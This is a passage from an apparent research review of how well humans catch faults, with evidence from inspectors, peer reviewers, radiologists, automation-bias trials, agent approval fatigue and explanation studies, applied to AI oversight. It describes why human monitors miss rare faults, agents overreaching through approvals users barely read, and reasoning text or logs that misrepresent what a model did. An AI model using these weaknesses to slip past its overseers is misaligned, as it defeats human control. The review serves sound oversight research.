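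Reviewers differed from one another, as inspectors do. If every reviewer had had the same independent 29% chance of spotting each error in the first paper, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors, but the actual figure was 1.9. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), citing a planted-error study of this kind, reports that nearly 25% of reviewers found at most one of nine errors.

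In the *BMJ* data, reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found more errors than those who did not, who missed most of the flaws. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others. These results don't support the idea that scores were low mainly because reviewers stopped once they had enough reasons to reject a paper.

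*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. This gives no sign that reviewers do far better outside experiments, where errors might be easier to find than planted ones. The figure isn't directly comparable to the one for planted errors, though, because a missing detail is different from a faulty method.

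Attempts to improve reviewers have had modest results. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at 10 studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the ability to detect errors. Few experiments can settle the matter, because the number of errors in the papers is usually unknown. Of 22 randomized trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, 20 used ordinary submissions and only two used papers with errors added.

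The published averages from the planted-error trials also leave out false alarms. Reviewers presumably criticized many things that the researchers had not planted. Calculating a false alarm rate would require deciding which of those criticisms were sound and how many passages could have attracted an unsound one. A hit rate of 30% alone therefore doesn't show how well these reviewers could distinguish flawed passages from sound ones.

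Reviewers may find so much less than inspectors partly because a paper has no fixed set of places to check, as an inspector has with a row of rivets. A methodological error can be in one sentence, in the relation between two sections, or in something the text omits, which readers can notice only if they know what should have been there. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study, which fits this explanation, though the experiments weren't designed to test it.

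### Code and proofs

In code review, a developer reads another person's proposed change before it becomes part of a program. Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants to review a change containing a well-known kind of security flaw, in which a program fails to check outside data before using it. Of the participants, 105 reported at least three years of professional experience. The researchers then warned those who had missed the flaw that one existed. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not.

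A warning mainly improves the search rather than the decision, since it tells people what to look for without teaching them to recognize it. A follow-up experiment supports this reading. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and other colleagues gave 150 developers code to review and found that asking them to focus on security raised the chance of detecting a vulnerability about eightfold. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it matched the flaws in the code. An overseer who knows which kind of fault to look for should therefore do much better than one who is only told to check the transcript, but this requires somebody to have thought of the fault beforehand.

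Experts may not even agree on what counts as a fault in a mathematical proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most kept their verdict, which suggests that they had a different standard and had not simply overlooked the problem.

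Bridge inspectors also disagree when they grade a structure's condition instead of looking for cracks. A project summary from UTRC, a US transportation research center, describes a federal study in which 49 inspectors from 25 states rated the same bridges. Each component received four or five different ratings. When experts disagree this much, a hit rate is meaningless until someone decides which rating is correct. Overseers who judge whether a model's explanation is "adequate" or its behavior "concerning" have the same problem unless their organization has defined those words.

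### Carrying the rates over to AI oversight

The table gives average rates, some of them calculated from published counts. "No figure" means the published results described here do not include a false alarm rate.

| Task | Fault | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting weapon parts (See) | Eight kinds of defect | 85% | 35% |
| Inspecting aircraft panels (FAA) | Cracks at rivets | 46% | 3% |
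| Inspecting aircraft clips (FAA) | Cracked clips | 70% | 4% |
| Inspecting a painted bridge (Campbell and colleagues) | Fatigue cracks | 65% | No rate; 90 false calls per inspector |
| Reviewing a medical paper (Godlee) | Eight planted weaknesses | About 25% | No figure |
| Reviewing medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | Nine planted major errors | 29% to 33% | No figure |
| Reviewing code (Braz and colleagues, 2021) | One security flaw | 59%, including finds after a warning | No figure |
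| Judging a proof (Inglis and colleagues) | Disputed validity | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |

The peer review rows are the closest match to reading a model's explanation. In both cases the reader has a long, fluent text about events they did not see, and the error may be in how the parts fit together. Code review is similar to checking an agent's work, because the reviewer can see the product itself. The proof study is the closest match to judging whether a chain of reasoning holds. The physical inspections are much less like overseeing a model, since a crack is physically present on the metal and the inspector knows roughly what one looks like. They still show how much people miss under fairly favorable conditions, and how often they miss a defect because they never looked closely at the right spot.

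Any of these rates could be too high or too low for an overseer. Overseers might do better than peer reviewers if they had more time, a narrower question and software to search the text. They might do worse because the experiments contained many faults, and people tend to miss more when faults are rare. Anyone with the right knowledge could also have spotted the planted errors from the papers alone, which isn't true of every confabulation.

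The aircraft study gives the best reason for caution about applying hit rates from one task to another. Its inspectors did two crack-finding tasks within two days, and the best performer on one was the worst on the other. If hit rates don't carry over from a metal panel to the aircraft beside it, we shouldn't expect them to carry over unchanged from medical papers to transcripts. Until there are direct measurements, a reasonable starting assumption for planning oversight is that a reader has about a 30% chance of catching each fault in open-ended reading. At that rate, one reader would miss a text's only serious fault about seven times in ten.

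## What happens when faults are rare and the system is usually right?

Most of the inspectors and reviewers in these experiments had many faults to find. The mock bridge at Purdue had 70 cracks, and each paper in the *BMJ* trial had nine major errors. An overseer of a good model may read hundreds of sound transcripts for every faulty one. People miss more faults when faults are rare, and also when the system has usually been right.

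### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a laboratory version of airport baggage screening and varied the prevalence of targets, meaning the share of images that contained one. People missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota report that later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer.

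The effect also appears in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The two settings differed in other ways, but radiologists had, if anything, less reason to be careful in the session, because no patient's treatment depended on it.

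The rarity of a particular kind of target seems to matter too. Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013) analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players had to spot 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. An overseer looking for sabotage has the same disadvantage, because sabotage is presumably much rarer than ordinary coding mistakes.

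### Missing more without seeing worse

The extra misses could come from lower sensitivity (d′) or from a higher criterion (c). The experiments mostly point to the criterion.

Suppose that people in the baggage task raised false alarms on 7% of the empty images at 50% prevalence (an invented figure, chosen to match their miss rate). Their d′ would be about 2.95 and their c would be 0. If d′ stayed the same while misses rose to 30%, c would rise to about 0.95 and the false alarm rate would fall below 1%. In 1,000 images with 10 targets, the old criterion would produce about 70 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. The new one would produce about 11, including three misses. The shift therefore makes sense if all errors are equally bad, but it does harm if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which is usually why an organization employs a checker.

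People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that prevalence moves two separate thresholds. The identification threshold is how much evidence a person needs before calling an object a target. The quitting threshold is how long the person searches before answering that nothing is there. As targets became rarer, people grew more reluctant to report one and answered "absent" faster, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target did not change. To catch a fault, an overseer has to look at it and then recognize it. Quitting early harms the first step, and a strict identification threshold harms the second.

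Eye tracking supports this division. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which people often never looked straight at a rare target, and were more likely to dismiss it when they did. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tested 141 students in searches where the target appeared 10% of the time. Those who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

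The evidence is mixed on whether making people slow down helps them detect rare faults. Peltier and Becker list forced slower responses among several measures that failed to raise detection, although another experiment found that delaying responses reduced the criterion shift. Telling people to try harder looks even less promising. Wolfe says in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things.

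### How large and how general is the shift?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with rare targets, mostly at 2% to 5% prevalence, to one with prevalence near 50%. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
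|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |

The minus sign means people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. A difference of 1.8 standard deviations is very large for a psychology experiment. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Still, they expect the shift in a new study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, a range in which every value is a shift toward missing more.

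As far as we can tell from the data, radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion about as much as novices did. The professionals may still find more targets overall because they start with better sensitivity. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Few experiments tested prevalence below 1%, where an overseer of a good model would often be working.

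### Feedback and the exceptions

In many of these experiments, people learned after every image whether they had been right. This feedback increased the shift by nearly one standard deviation, though the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, almost every message confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. False feedback can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers falsely told people that they had missed a target on a fifth of the images they had correctly judged empty. Those people then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms.

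In some experiments, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite examples from studies of spotting driving hazards, matching faces and identifying cancerous blood cells, the last with both experts and novices. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even counted more borderline cases as targets when targets became rare.

Nobody tells an overseer after each approved transcript whether it was sound, so figures from laboratory studies that give feedback may overstate the effect on oversight. But radiologists in a clinic seldom learn at once whether they were right, and they missed more than twice as many cancers there as in the test session. Dewis and colleagues gave their participants no feedback and still found the effect.

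*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports no low-prevalence effect in either radiologists or novices. Ten people from each group each searched 2,000 lung images for three kinds of lesion. Cancers appeared in 2% of images, nodules that can be early cancers in 8%, and bullae, which are often harmless, in 40%. The radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers and 4.3% of the bullae, although rarity alone would make them miss a larger share of the cancers. The novices missed 11.5% of the cancers and 6.7% of the bullae, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

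Nakashima and colleagues attribute the result to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious. That seems plausible, and it suggests that overseers should know which faults matter most. But the study gave participants two advantages that an overseer who finds nothing for a week lacks. Half of the images contained a lesion of some kind, so nobody got used to answering "absent", and the lesions were black, gray and white circles, which were easy to tell apart.

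Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, as if they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Peltier and Becker report that they and other researchers could not reproduce this result.

### Attention over a long watch

People watching for rare signals also tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the decline as well documented, but its size depends on the task and can be zero. Peltier and Becker had students watch letters for about 15 minutes and press a button whenever an X followed an A, which happened 40 times in 410 letters. The students' score, hits minus false alarms, was about two percentage points higher in the last quarter than in the first.

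Fifteen minutes is short, and a signal in every tenth letter is not very rare. There is no good figure for how much worse a person gets at spotting faults over several hours of reading transcripts. Wolfe points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. A finished transcript also stays up, so figures from those experiments would not transfer directly. Watching an agent work live is closer to a vigilance task, because the reader can fall behind while the agent carries on.

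Dewis and colleagues tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Sixty people searched for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

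That would considerably change the usual account, but it doesn't yet fit all the other findings. People whose minds wandered took longer to answer "absent", while rare targets make people answer faster, so mind wandering can't by itself explain why people stop searching early when targets are rare. Inattention would also ordinarily lower sensitivity, which the meta-analysis did not find. Both processes may well operate at once, and an overseer could be reluctant to report a fault in one transcript and inattentive during the next.

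### Trusting a system that is usually right

In the search experiments, people judged the images without seeing a machine's answer, but an overseer usually sees the answer of the system under review. People tend to accept a machine's answer without enough checking (automation bias). In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice when an AI system they relied on began to fail.

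Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The experimenters told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its recommendations were actually right for 90% of the sounds in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth. In that last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

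The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians must have given the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when they were asked directly about changes.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. This step, which designers often propose to keep people thinking for themselves, did not help. In the last block, the final answers of the physicians who judged first were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points, calculated from the published figures, so it is too uncertain to show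 that judging first does harm.

In the same group, the physicians' first answers, given before they saw any recommendation, did not become significantly less accurate across the blocks, even though they heard and saw the same mismatched material. The AI's advice then made their final answers less accurate. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

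Reviewers did not improve on the AI when it was working well, either. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and physicians using it were right 81% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than physicians working alone. The experiment is limited because reliability always fell in the same order and much faster than it probably would in a hospital. Nearly half of the participants also had no professional experience, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. Even so, most participants did not notice when the AI failed completely, which ought to be easier to notice than a small decline.

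### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 paper, argues that repeated prompts lead users to stop paying close attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

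The direct evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful the longer they used such tools. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes did not check at all when a deadline was close. These self-reports don't measure how often users approve harmful requests, or how that rate changes between the tenth prompt and the hundredth.

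*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt does not show what is inside the script, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help. Because the study collected reports of trouble, it cannot show how often users approve requests and nothing goes wrong.

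In one arm of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on agent actions that go beyond what the user wanted, users wrote standing rules about what the agent could do and when it had to ask. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in that arm, and users had personally approved 133 of them (90%). This shows that approval prompts can fail to stop overreach, but not that fatigue was the reason. Users in this arm saw fewer prompts about overreach than the other users did, and approved a larger share of them. Fatigue appears in the study only as a possible added problem in longer use.

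Experienced users may also replace one kind of checking with another. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newer users but also interrupted the agent more often. This could be a reasonable way to use limited attention if they interrupt at the right moments.

The low-prevalence research suggests one reason why people might become less careful faster when approving commands than when reviewing finished transcripts. After a user approves a command, the agent usually carries on without trouble. If users take this as confirmation that they were right to approve, permission prompts provide the kind of immediate feedback that makes people more reluctant to report a fault. No experiment described here has tested this.

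### Why a better model can be harder to check

As a model improves, its faults become rarer and its users have more reason to trust it. The table gives a rough illustration, applying the miss rates from the 2005 baggage task to 1,000 transcripts from three models of different quality.

| Faulty transcripts | Miss rate | Faults missed | Faults caught | Transcripts read per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
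| 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 | 2 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 | 12 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 143 |

The reader still misses the fewest faults with the best model, so none of this is a reason to prefer a worse one. But the reader catches a smaller share of the best model's faults and reads far more to find each one, even without counting the time spent on false alarms. If the three faults missed with the best model are more serious than the 35 missed with the worst, the lower count is not much of an advantage.

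The remaining faults probably also look more like sound work, because developers find and fix obvious errors first. That would lower the reader's sensitivity, on top of any shift in the criterion. If a good model later gets worse, perhaps after an update or on an unfamiliar kind of task, readers may keep trusting it, as the physicians did with the AI in their trial.

An organization would also struggle to measure how well its readers perform. Peltier and Becker scored each student on 27 rare targets. At a prevalence of 0.3%, about the rate of breast cancer in screening, a reader would need to read 9,000 transcripts to encounter 27 faults. Testing readers on a set in which half the items are faulty is much quicker, and the students' scores at 50% prevalence predicted their scores at 10% fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. But the average score (hits minus false alarms) fell from 56 percentage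 points to 40 when targets became rare. A test with many faults can therefore help identify the better readers, but it exaggerates how much they will catch at work. This is one argument for planting known faults in their ordinary workload instead.

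## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

People who trust a system too much might check its answers more carefully if it also showed the reasons for them. Some explanations of single predictions highlight the parts of an image or text that most influenced the model, often as a colored heatmap. Others list how much each input contributed, show similar examples from the training data, or give a short written reason. In most experiments, these explanations did not help people find the model's errors. In most of the exceptions, the explanation made the answer easier to check.

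### What a good test looks like

In a good test, the model is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how often people reject its wrong answers and how often they accept its right ones. Overall accuracy can't replace these two counts. If a model is right three times out of four, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

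In an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read short written reasons. In a separate comparison, half saw two partial assessments next to the overall advice, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications.

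In the table, the fault to catch is wrong advice. The last two columns give people's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published averages.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Written reasons | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Overall advice only | 41.9% | 30.2% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
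| Overall advice and partial assessments | 35.8% | 25.3% | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The written reasons led to significantly more correct decisions, but only because people accepted more of the right advice. The reasons did not measurably change how much of the wrong advice people rejected. The partial assessments did not change d′ but raised c, so people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. This happened only when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. An overseer could likewise trust two readouts more because they agree, even if both share a source of error.

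These d′ values are all far below the weapon-parts inspectors' 1.4, even though the participants had bought or evaluated used cars before and could study the photographs and specifications themselves. The groups judged between 62% and 67% of the prices correctly, and would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI's advice.

### Early results

In an experiment on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues studied spurious cues, which go along with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. They concluded in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022) that explanations may not help people find such a cue when they don't already know about it.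 Similarly, the code reviewers in earlier experiments did much better once somebody had told them what kind of flaw to look for.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four explanation methods for image classifiers in 19 studies with 950 people. They hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. With heatmaps from GradCAM, a common method, people accepted 72% of the model's correct bird identifications as correct, but also 67% of its wrong ones. Across the methods and image sets, d′ was between about 0 and 0.5, where 0 means people could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

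In another task, the heatmaps were informative mainly when the model was already right. Participants saw four possible answers, each with its own heatmap, and had to pick the correct one. They did so 71% of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly and 26% of the time when it had not. Guessing would have given 25%.

Better heatmaps might not be enough to help people catch a model's mistakes. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Some saw artificial heatmaps designed to give the answer away. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 68% for people without heatmaps, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. More people could describe an important difference between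 the models with the artificial heatmaps (42%) than without any (17%), but this did not clearly improve their choices.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of fraud analysts who reviewed real online purchases. The analysts did no better with any of three popular explanation methods than with the model's score alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the prediction did not improve it further.

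### Cheaper to check than to work out

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out afresh. The paper uses this to explain why most explanations fail and a few succeed. It compares verifying an answer to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, coloring a large map with three colors so that no neighbors match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

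If an AI names the exit to a maze and draws the path to it, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. The AI chose one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

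In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits. Others who received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but following them took too much work. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit.

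A little arithmetic shows when checking pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maze takes five minutes to solve and one minute to check, and that the AI is right about 80 mazes out of 100. Someone who checks all 100 paths and then solves the 20 mazes where the path fails spends 200 minutes, compared with 500 minutes for solving everything. If the checks are reliable, checking saves time whenever

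time to check < share of correct answers × time to solve

Here, a check has to take less than four minutes. But a person can also accept every answer, which takes no time. Compared with that, the 200 minutes yield 20 corrections, or one every 10 minutes. If the AI were wrong about only one maze in 100, the single correction would take 105 minutes. People may therefore stop checking a good model even when each check is quick, unless an error matters a great deal to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

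A cited passage can make an answer easier to check, just as a drawn path makes a maze solution easier to check. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without reading the rest of the article.

The same kind of highlighting fails when the answer depends on the whole text. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show which words led the model to its label, but to check that label, the reader still has to read the whole review, as they would without the AI.

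Fok and Weld collected 29 results and judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These results closely fit the idea that explanations help when they let people check the answer, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments.

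Fok and Weld's argument is only about checking whether an answer is right. For that purpose, they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant, because a path through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, even if the AI drew the path after finding the answer some other way. Faithfulness matters more to an overseer who wants to know why a model deleted a file. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing models, which they leave out of their argument.

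### Long tasks and unclear ones

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most when the task is hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and, with an AI's help, choose each person's profession from five options. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without help.

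On the easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared on the hardest ones. The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin, because the link with difficulty was significant for how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong (p = 0.039), but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). With or without the highlights, people accepted the AI's wrong answers more often than people working without the AI chose those answers, even on the easiest biographies.

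Mazes and biographies are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but it has one clear solution, and nobody disputes whether a line crosses a wall. A hard biography could describe people in two professions, though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting the word "patients" does not help a reader decide between a physician and a surgeon, because both treat patients.

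Overseers do both kinds of work. To check whether an agent ran the tests it reported, an overseer may have to search a very long log, and a pointer to the right line would save most of that effort. Deciding whether an ambiguous remark in a transcript is "concerning" is more like the hard biographies, because the overseer lacks a standard for judging it. An explanation can show which words to consider, but it can't supply that standard.

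### When the explanation is partly wrong

The explanations in the maze experiments always described the AI's path accurately. Real explanations contain errors, and *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied how these affect medical readers. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw the AI's suggested finding alone for 20 images, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Medical correctness is different from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately without matching how the model reached its finding.

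Averaged over all images, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also had a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heatmap. The worst combination was a wrong finding with a largely correct text, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

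Explanations helped when sound ones came with right answers and poor ones with wrong answers. In those cases, participants were 4.5 to 7.1 points more accurate with both text and heatmap than in each of the other conditions. But nobody can select such cases in advance without already knowing which answers are wrong. To help reliably, an explanation method would have to produce visibly worse explanations whenever the model made a mistake, and there is no particular reason to expect a fluent text generator to do this.

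The participants' preferences were a poor guide. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

Explanations can also be wrong about the model itself. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated AI because this kind of error can be varied precisely only with an invented model. They showed 200 people wavy lines that the AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly mattered. For some participants, it covered exactly the right stretch. For others, they shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants had to predict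 the AI's answers on 20 new lines.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have given 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% in the right place hardly helped most people. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to show whether small errors in a heatmap do harm. Even with perfect heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only about half of those could name the rule.

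The simulated AI was never wrong, so this experiment tested whether people could learn how a model works, not whether they could catch its mistakes. Still, it suggests that an explanation with a moderately high faithfulness score may be of little use to the reader. People with bad explanations also did not reliably notice the problem. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, about four in ten still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect heatmaps.

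### Explanations that did help

The successful explanations tend to point people to evidence about the question instead of describing the model. After disappointing results with fraud analysts, Chen, Talwalkar and their colleagues turned to matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made participants more confident but led to worse choices. The researchers then highlighted similar passages in the two documents, whether or not these had influenced the model. People did better with these highlights than with the model's score alone.

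Citations have produced similar gains. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that linked its statements about a data set to the steps of the analysis behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these links than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect statements as less accurate with the links than with either no explanation or the program code. These results suggest that the links can help people tell correct statements from incorrect ones, although participants only rated accuracy and did not have to act on their ratings. As with the written maze directions, code may have helped less because the relevant information takes more effort to extract.

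In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased "appropriate switching" (roughly, changing one's answer when one should) by 12%. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not make people accept more wrong verdicts than having no explanation did, whereas free-standing summaries had misled people in earlier studies.

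Evidence-based explanations are still not a safe default. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support across three studies. In one task, people with explanations recovered from the AI's errors most often. In another, people with explanations written by a language model recovered least often, though the differences there were not significant. An organization would have to test an explanation on the task its overseers do, using cases that include known errors.

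A reader can use a citation to confirm that the quoted passage exists and supports the answer, but not that the rest of the source agrees with it. *Show me the evidence* warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. To find out what an explanation has left out, the reader has to go through the remaining material, and checking the answer then takes almost as much work as doing the task without help.

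## How well do people read a model's reasoning text and action logs?

Reasoning text and action logs cover the steps leading to a result, so they seem to give an overseer more to check than a heatmap or a list of influential words, which explains a single prediction. But the text may not reflect what happened, as when a model's reasoning leaves out what drove the answer or a log lists an action that never took place. A reader may also overlook or misread accurate text. More time or a better display might prevent such mistakes, but even careful reading can't repair an unfaithful text. Few experiments separate unfaithful text from misreading.

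### Which sentence made the difference?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced a later one. To find the influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. The model always picked its most likely next word, so random variation could not cause the change. A second language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

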